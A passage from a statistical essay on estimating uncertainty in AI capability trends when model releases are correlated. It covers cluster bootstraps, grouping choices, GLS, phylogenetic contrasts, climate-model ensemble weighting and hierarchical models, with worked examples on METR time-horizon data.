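Some textbooks suggest that the basic formula is safe with about 50 groups, but MacKinnon and colleagues reject any fixed threshold. Twenty groups can be enough if they are similar in size, while 200 can be too few if their sizes differ greatly. In one simulation they cite, one of 201 groups held half the observations, and a test at the 5% level rejected a true hypothesis nearly 50% of the time. Studies that group American corporations by state have a similar problem, because roughly half are registered in Delaware. OpenAI's share of the ECI record is even larger,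 and the record covers only three laboratories.

Questions about a single laboratory cause a similar failure. An analyst might test whether Meta's models lie below the trend by giving Meta its own intercept in the regression. Least squares then makes Meta's residuals add up to zero, so a formula that groups by laboratory gives almost no uncertainty for Meta. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, the standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five or more.

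### Resampling whole lineages

A bootstrap can account for the groups by drawing whole lineages instead of single releases and refitting the line to all the releases in the lineages drawn. This procedure, the *pairs cluster bootstrap*, works for almost any statistical model and needs no formula for the variance.

The bootstrap needs many groups, however, because it can only recombine the groups in the data. With the four METR releases grouped by company, there are three possible results. A quarter of the draws contain only Anthropic releases and give 113 days, a quarter contain only OpenAI releases and give 137, and the rest contain both and give 120. The bootstrap interval would be 113 to 137 days, no matter how many draws the analyst made.

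Four lineages are only slightly better. All four appear in 9% of draws, while 33% contain only two. Another 1.6% contain a single lineage, and in Layout A these draws have no slope because every release has the same date. Discarding draws that can't be fitted may bias the variance, and Hansen warns of a similar problem in studies with few treated groups. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller found in 2008 that a bootstrap over whole groups rejected true hypotheses too often with fewer than 30 groups.

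### Random signs for each lineage

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller proposed the *wild cluster bootstrap* instead. It keeps every release and its date, and varies only the deviations from the trend. To test whether some slope b₀ is compatible with the data, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Fit a line with its slope fixed at b₀ and only its height free, and record the residuals.
2. Draw +1 or −1 at random for each lineage, and multiply all the lineage's residuals by that number.
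3. Add the changed residuals back to the line from step 1 to create an artificial set of scores.
4. Fit an ordinary line to these scores and calculate its t-statistic, the difference between its slope and b₀ divided by the cluster-robust standard error.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The p-value is the share of artificial t-statistics at least as large, ignoring their signs, as the one from the real data.

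The 95% confidence interval contains every b₀ whose p-value is above 0.05. The artificial data preserve any correlation among a lineage's residuals because those residuals change sign together. The method assumes that each lineage's deviations were equally likely to have had the opposite sign. It can use cluster-robust standard errors, which are too small, because the artificial t-statistics contain much the same error as the real one.

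With G lineages there are only 2^G patterns of signs, or 16 for four lineages. Reversing every sign in a pattern changes the sign of the t-statistic but not its size, so the 16 patterns give at most eight different sizes. One pattern reproduces the real data, and its reverse gives a t-statistic of the same size, so the p-value can't fall below 2/16, or 1/8.

For example, each of the four METR releases can be treated as its own lineage. Their horizons rise with each release, from 60 to 320 minutes, and no other pattern of signs gives as large a t-statistic against zero growth. Yet the p-value for zero growth is 1/8. No slope has a p-value below 0.05, so the 95% interval is infinitely wide. This version needs at least six lineages to reject any slope at the 5% level.

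Software that draws 999 patterns from the same few possibilities can hide the limitation. *Reworking Wild Bootstrap Based Inference for Clustered Errors* (Webb, 2014) gives an example in which the t-statistic from the real data appears 31 times among 999 draws. The p-value ranges from 0.14 to 0.20, depending on how the analyst counts these ties. In 50,000 simulations with five groups, Webb counted ties at their midpoint and obtained 199 different p-values, although the distinct patterns allow only 16.

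Webb's solution replaces the random signs with six equally likely weights: ±√(1/2), ±1 and ±√(3/2). Four lineages then allow 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. Six of these give every lineage the same weight, which reproduces the size of the original t-statistic, so the smallest possible p-value is 6/1,296, or about 0.005. The extra weights make the possible p-values more finely spaced without adding evidence about how lineages vary.

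To compare the methods, Webb simulated datasets of five to 30 groups, with 30 observations in each group. Half the variance of both the errors and the explanatory variable was common to the group. Standard regression tests at the 5% level rejected a true hypothesis nearly half the time, as expected from the Kloek–Moulton factor of 8.25 for this design. Cluster-robust standard errors reduced this rate a great deal, and using G − 1 degrees of freedom reduced it further, but the tests still rejected too often with very few groups. The two-point bootstrap had a rejection rate close to 5% with five to ten groups. Webb considers this result deceptive because it relied on p-values that were not really single numbers. The six-point version worked well even with five groups.

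Cameron, Gelbach and Miller had also reported reliable results with as few as five groups. But these tests were run under easier conditions than AI trends present. Webb's groups were all the same size, whereas one laboratory may contribute ten releases and another only one.

Unequal groups can make the wild bootstrap reject the null hypothesis too rarely, whereas the standard formulas reject it too often. Simulations by MacKinnon and Webb show that the wild bootstrap almost never rejects when the test concerns a single group, as with Meta's lag. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023) combines the wild bootstrap with the jackknife and gets much more reliable results with few or unequal groups. The combination still rejects too rarely when the test concerns only a few of the groups.

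In their guide, MacKinnon and colleagues recommend almost always running at least one version of the wild bootstrap and comparing the result with the CV3 interval. If the two are similar, the number of groups is probably not a serious problem. If they differ a lot, further methods are needed, and with four lineages a difference is likely.

### Which releases belong together

Every method so far assumes the groups are already defined, but the analyst has to choose them. Grouping by laboratory is easy because the maker of each release is public. It gives two groups in METR's original trend and three in the ECI record. Grouping by base model gives more groups and puts the most similar releases together, but it often requires information that companies don't disclose. It also ignores any lead or lag that a laboratory carries over from one base model to the next.

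MacKinnon and Webb simulated the effects of grouping observations too narrowly and too broadly. Groups that are too narrow lead to far too many false rejections, and adding observations to the same groups makes this worse. Overly broad groups do less harm, but they still cause some false rejections and needlessly wide intervals, especially if few groups remain.

One common rule is to use the broadest feasible groups, but MacKinnon and colleagues call this dangerous when it leaves only a few groups. Another is to try several groupings and keep the one with the largest standard error. For the four METR releases, the basic cluster-robust formula gives a standard error of 0.00073 when they are grouped by company, 0.00090 when the two earlier releases form one group and the two later releases another, and 0.00155 when each release is its own group. The second rule would therefore mean not grouping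 the releases. This doesn't show that they are independent, because the two smaller standard errors each come from only two groups.

Formal tests for the right level of grouping exist, but they sometimes miss real similarity, and an analyst who uses one to choose the grouping will then report an interval that is too narrow. If the base models are unknown, it is safer to publish the results for every plausible grouping.

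No grouping by laboratory or base model allows for a common shock that crosses the groups. *Two-way clustering* tries to cover both kinds of similarity. It calculates the sum of squares in the sandwich formula once with groups by laboratory and once with groups by period, adds the two, and subtracts the sum for releases that share both so as not to count them twice. Like the other methods, it needs many groups, but now in both directions. For the four METR releases, leaving out the small-sample corrections, the calculation is

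350 + 536 − 2,368 = −1,482

A variance cannot be negative, so the method gives no standard error. Leaving out the subtraction guarantees a positive variance, but the estimate would still come from only two companies and two periods.

Grouping by period also assumes that each shock ends with its period. If the effect of reasoning training lasts, all later releases share it, leaving only two groups: releases before the change and releases after it. To account for both lineages and lasting shocks, the analyst needs to model the correlation between releases directly.

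## Weighting releases by how much they share

An analyst who is willing to guess how strongly releases resemble one another can put the guess into the fit itself. *Generalised least squares* (GLS), which the mathematician Alexander Aitken described in 1935, starts from a square table of assumed covariances, the matrix Σ. Each release has one row and one column. The diagonal contains the variances of the errors, and every other entry is the covariance of two errors. The estimate is

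β = (XᵀΣ⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀΣ⁻¹y

Here y lists the scores, X has a column of ones and a column of release dates, and β contains the height and slope of the line. If the errors are independent and equally variable, the formula gives the ordinary least-squares line. If the errors are correlated and Σ is correct, no other unbiased weighting of the scores gives a more precise estimate of β.

The smallest case is an average of three releases. Two are siblings whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, the third has an error uncorrelated with theirs, and every error has a variance of 1.

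| Σ | Sibling A | Sibling B | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Sibling B | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Outsider | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For an average, X is a column of ones, and each release's weight is proportional to the sum of its row in Σ⁻¹. That sum is 1/1.9, or 0.526, for each sibling and 1 for the outsider. The sums total 2.05, so the weights are about 0.26 for each sibling and 0.49 for the outsider. The total is also the effective sample size. Equal weights would give an effective sample size of 1.88, so the best possible weights improve precision by only 9%.

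Down-weighting the siblings changes the estimate but does not by itself correct the interval. If software uses these weights but still treats the errors as independent, it computes the variance as the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.37, the same as for 2.7 independent releases. The covariance between the siblings adds another 0.12, so the true variance is 0.49 and the reported interval is 13% too narrow.

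A wrong guess about the correlation does little harm to the estimate. If the three releases were independent, the unequal weights would reduce the effective sample size only from 3 to 2.7. The interval depends much more on the guess, so an analyst might reasonably keep the ordinary line and use Σ only to calculate its error.

If Σ describes a random walk, the same formula gives the slope of the line from the first release to the last.

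The matrix is hard to fill in because twelve releases have 66 different covariances, which have to come from a rule with only a few unknown numbers. Biologists and climate scientists have each developed such rules.

### Species on a family tree

Biologists face Galton's problem whenever they compare species, because close relatives inherit many traits from the same ancestor. In 1985 Joseph Felsenstein proposed a solution based on the evolutionary tree. He assumed that a trait changes by a random walk along each branch. Two species then share only the changes that happened before their lineages split, so their covariance is proportional to the length of the branches they share.

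Suppose two species shared nine million years of ancestry before splitting one million years ago, and a third branched off at the start of those nine million years. The correlation between the first two is 9/10, so the three species have the same correlation matrix as the three releases.

Felsenstein's *independent contrasts* give the same weights as GLS without inverting a matrix. The difference between the two siblings depends only on what happened after they split, so it has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and is independent of everything they share. The biologist then replaces the siblings with their average, placed at their common ancestor. Because the average is only an estimate of the ancestor, the biologist lengthens the branch leading to it by half a million years, to 9.5 million. The difference between this estimated ancestor and the third species has a variance of 9.5 + 10 = 19.5. The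 estimate for the root of the tree gives the siblings a combined weight of 10/19.5, or 51%, and the third species 49%.

*Phylogenetic least squares* puts the whole matrix into the GLS formula instead, and gives the same slope as the contrasts in a regression of one trait on another. Biologists often multiply all the covariances between species by a number λ, which they estimate from the data. Setting λ = 1 leaves the covariances as the tree implies, and λ = 0 makes the species independent.

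A tree suits AI releases in one respect, because it allows two updates of one base model to be more alike than two base models from the same laboratory, whereas a single ρ applies equally to all members of a group. But biologists can estimate branch lengths from differences in DNA, and nobody has a comparable measure of how much of their deviation two Claude models share. AI releases also have different dates, as fossils do, whereas living species all exist today and so cannot show a trend over time on their own.

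A tree also cannot represent a release with two parents. The small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's examples inherit from both R1 and their Qwen or Llama base. An analyst cannot give such a model a correlation of 0.9 with each parent and treat the parents as unrelated, because some combinations of the three scores would then have negative variance. Correlations of 0.9 with both parents require the parents to have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other. If the parents are unrelated, the model cannot have a correlation above 0.71 with both.

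It is safer to build each release's error from separate parts, such as one each for the base model, the teacher model and the laboratory, because the resulting matrix is always consistent.

### Climate models with shared code

Climate scientists have worked on a closer parallel for years. They forecast warming by combining many computer models of the climate. *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues, 2026) counts over 84 of these models from at least 43 institutes. Institutes contribute the models they have, rather than models chosen to form a sample, and some run adapted versions of other institutes' models. *Climate Model Code Genealogy and its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2023) traces the code of 167 models and finds 12 main families.

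Weighting climate models by family lowered the estimate of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, according to a brief from the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024). Kuma and colleagues report that it also reduced an apparent disagreement between two generations of models.

Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, propose a weight for each model i that depends on both its accuracy and its originality:

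wᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / [1 + Σⱼ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²)]

Dᵢ is the distance between the model's output and observations of the real climate, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between the outputs of models i and j. Σ is an ordinary sum over all the other models. A model with no close neighbours has a denominator of about 1. Two identical models each have a denominator of 2, so each gets half the weight it would get alone, and adding a copy doesn't change the result. If two models are σ_S apart, each gets 0.73 of the weight it would get alone. For two identical models and a distant third of equal accuracy, the rule gives shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, close to the GLS weights.

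The constants σ_D and σ_S are matters of judgement. To choose σ_D, Knutti and colleagues treated each model in turn as if it were the real climate and used the others to predict its Arctic sea ice. A 5–95% range should contain the outcome about 90% of the time, which required a σ_D of at least 0.37. But near-duplicates made this test too easy, because they predict each other unusually well. With only one model per institution, the test gave 0.57, and the forecast ranges became about 20% wider. Checking an AI trend by leaving out single releases has the same weakness.

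In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) compared the errors of 24 climate models on 35 quantities, such as rainfall and wind, to estimate how many independent models they were equivalent to. They put this effective number at 7.5 to 9 after removing the error pattern common to all the models, and at only three or four with it included. They estimated that a 25th model would add 1% to 1.5% more information, compared with about 4% if the models were independent.

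Shared institutions explain little of this. Removing six models that had a close relative in the collection raised the effective number by less than 10%. Features common to nearly all the models mattered more than which centre had built them. The AI equivalent would be a common shock or a flaw in a shared test.

An effective number of models is not always the effective sample size for an average. One of Pennell and Reichler's two methods uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much of the variation lies in each of several independent directions:

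effective number = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

When every pair of models has the same correlation ρ, the effective number of models calculated from eigenvalues is n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ²]. For the error of an average, the effective number is n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. At a correlation of 0.5, 24 models count as 3.6 by the eigenvalue formula but only 1.9 for an average. Using the eigenvalue formula to set the error of an average would therefore make the reported interval too narrow.

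### What AI forecasters can borrow

The part of Knutti's formula that weights models by accuracy has no use in a capability trend. Climate models all describe the same planet, so a model far from the observations deserves less trust. AI releases are the observations, so giving less weight to those far from the trend line would weaken the evidence that the line is wrong.

Knutti and colleagues worry that the similarity half of the formula might unfairly penalise two independent models that become alike simply because both are getting closer to reality. Accurate language models also agree on most answers, so reducing a release's weight for shared answers would tend to count the strongest releases least.

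Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, conclude that dependence among models has to be judged separately for each use, rather than treated as a fixed property of the set. They also find that a family tree is an imperfect analogy for how models are related, because modelling groups borrow single components from one another. One study they review found that two models' results were measurably more alike when the models shared even one component, such as the ocean or the sea ice.

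Abramowitz and colleagues recommend using one model per institution by default, but dropping near-copies from different institutions and keeping models from the same institution that take clearly different approaches. These exceptions apply well to AI. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 count as one model for this purpose, while two base models from one laboratory may not. The default would reduce the ECI record to three releases, far too few for a trend. Climate scientists can use it because they have dozens of institutes and each model produces its own forecast for the whole century.

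Abramowitz and colleagues discourage any weighting that has not passed a test on new data. In one study they describe, choosing climate models by how well they matched past average temperatures improved predictions for later decades, but choosing them by how well they matched the past temperature trend did not. People forecasting AI capabilities have little except past trends to use. *How climate projections change with different model subsets*, from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, reports that tuning to a single measure also makes the uncertainty estimates too narrow.

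### A trend with laboratory and lineage effects

A *hierarchical model* builds the matrix from the sources of similarity. For capability trends it might be

yᵢ = a + b·tᵢ + L + F + rᵢ + mᵢ

where L is an effect common to all releases from one laboratory, F is common to one lineage, rᵢ belongs to the single release and mᵢ is its measurement error. The effects in each layer vary around zero with their own standard deviation. The Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data already includes release effects, and an analyst could add the other layers in the same way.

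Four standard deviations are enough to calculate the correlation between every pair of releases, however many releases there are. Suppose that L, F and r each have a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings and that measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. The total variance is then 3 × 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.52. Two releases from the same lineage share L and F, so their correlation is 0.18 / 0.52, or 0.35. Two releases from different lineages of one laboratory share only L, so their correlation is 0.09 / 0.52, or 0.17.

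The analyst can separate m from r only because METR's intervals give the size of the measurement error independently. In this example, the true capabilities of two siblings have a correlation of 0.67, but measurement noise reduces the observed correlation to about half that. Shared tasks also make the measurement errors covary, and METR's bootstrap could supply those covariances.

None of these layers includes a common shock. To allow for a lasting one, the analyst can replace the fixed line a + b·t with a random walk with drift. This adds another standard deviation to estimate from very little evidence.

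Hierarchical models estimate each laboratory's effect by *partial pooling*, a compromise between believing its releases completely and ignoring where they came from. If the trend is known, and leaving lineages aside, the model multiplies a laboratory's average deviation by

τ² / (τ² + ω²/n)

where τ is the standard deviation between laboratories, ω is that of single releases, measurement error included, and n is the laboratory's number of releases. With the values above, τ is 0.3 and ω is 0.58. If a laboratory's releases average 0.6 doublings below the trend, its estimated effect is −0.13 with one release, −0.31 with four and −0.44 with ten. One bad release is mostly bad luck, but ten suggest a real lag.

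All this requires a value for τ, the standard deviation of true effects among laboratories in general, and three or four laboratories are too few to estimate it precisely. Even if we knew the true effects of three laboratories exactly, and they were −0.3, 0 and +0.3 doublings, the 95% interval for τ would run from 0.16 to 1.9 doublings. With 30 laboratories and the same spread, it would run from 0.24 to 0.40.

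A Bayesian analysis fills this gap with its *prior*, the range of values the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. A common choice for a standard deviation is the upper half of a bell curve centred on zero. The table shows the average estimate of τ for the same three laboratories under three such priors.

| Scale of the prior (doublings) | Estimated standard deviation between laboratories |
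|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.81 |

With 30 laboratories, all three priors would give about 0.3, but with only three, the result largely reflects the prior, and the software prints an equally neat interval in each case. Choosing a prior for the standard deviations is in effect choosing ρ. Most readers will find it easier to judge whether siblings have a correlation of 0.2 or 0.8 than whether a prior should have a scale of 0.3 or 1, so fixing ρ at several values and showing the result for each is more transparent.

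### Forecasting when ρ is unknown

A forecaster can turn this into a routine:

1. List the plausible groupings before fitting anything: by company, by base model where known, and by period.
2. Choose a low, a middle and a high correlation for each grouping, and add a case in which deviations last.
3. Fit the trend by GLS in each case, estimating the scatter afresh, and calculate a prediction interval for a future release.
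4. Publish all the results, including the fit that ignores the correlations, as Knutti and colleagues advise for climate forecasts.
5. Compare the widths of the intervals with the errors of past forecasts.

The table does this for the four releases that METR measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. The last two columns forecast the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released 73 days after Opus 4.5. The interval for each doubling time is in brackets.

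| Assumed similarity | Doubling time in days | Forecast (hours) | 95% prediction interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 (66–687) | 9.1 | 1.9–42 |
| 0.5 within a company | 117 (78–234) | 8.4 | 3.2–22 |
| 0.9 within a company | 116 (92–158) | 8.1 | 4.8–14 |
| 0.5 within a period | 122 (54 to no growth) | 8.9 | 0.9–90 |
| Random walk | 113 (40 to no growth) | 8.3 | 1.4–50 |

The doubling time and the forecast barely change. The company rows are slightly lower than the first row, mainly because they carry over the shortfall of Anthropic's two earlier releases. The intervals differ much more, with an upper end three times the lower end in the narrowest and 100 times in the widest. Their width depends on the assumed ρ, so publishing only one row would present that assumption as a result.

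METR's measurement of about 12 hours lies inside all five intervals. In four of the rows, the forecast missed it by 0.5 to 1.6 standard errors. With a correlation of 0.9 within companies, the forecast missed by 3.2 standard errors, which would happen only about 9% of the time if that row were right. This is evidence against the most confident row, but it is weak because it comes from one result.

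A forecaster with several past forecasts can divide each miss by its predicted standard error, square the ratios, average them and take the square root. The result should be near 1, and a value of 2 would suggest doubling the width of the intervals. Overlapping forecasts should not count separately, which leaves few to work with. On three independent forecasts, even a perfectly calibrated method would score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.77 in 95% of cases, so only a very bad result is informative.

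Farmer and Lafond's forecasts for 53 other technologies offer a further check. They implied yearly shocks of roughly 0.8 to 1.4 doublings at METR's original growth rate. With three years of data, shocks of that size give a 95% prediction interval one year ahead that extends by a factor of between 3.5 and 9 in either direction. A forecaster whose interval is narrower needs a reason to think that AI progresses more steadily than those technologies did.
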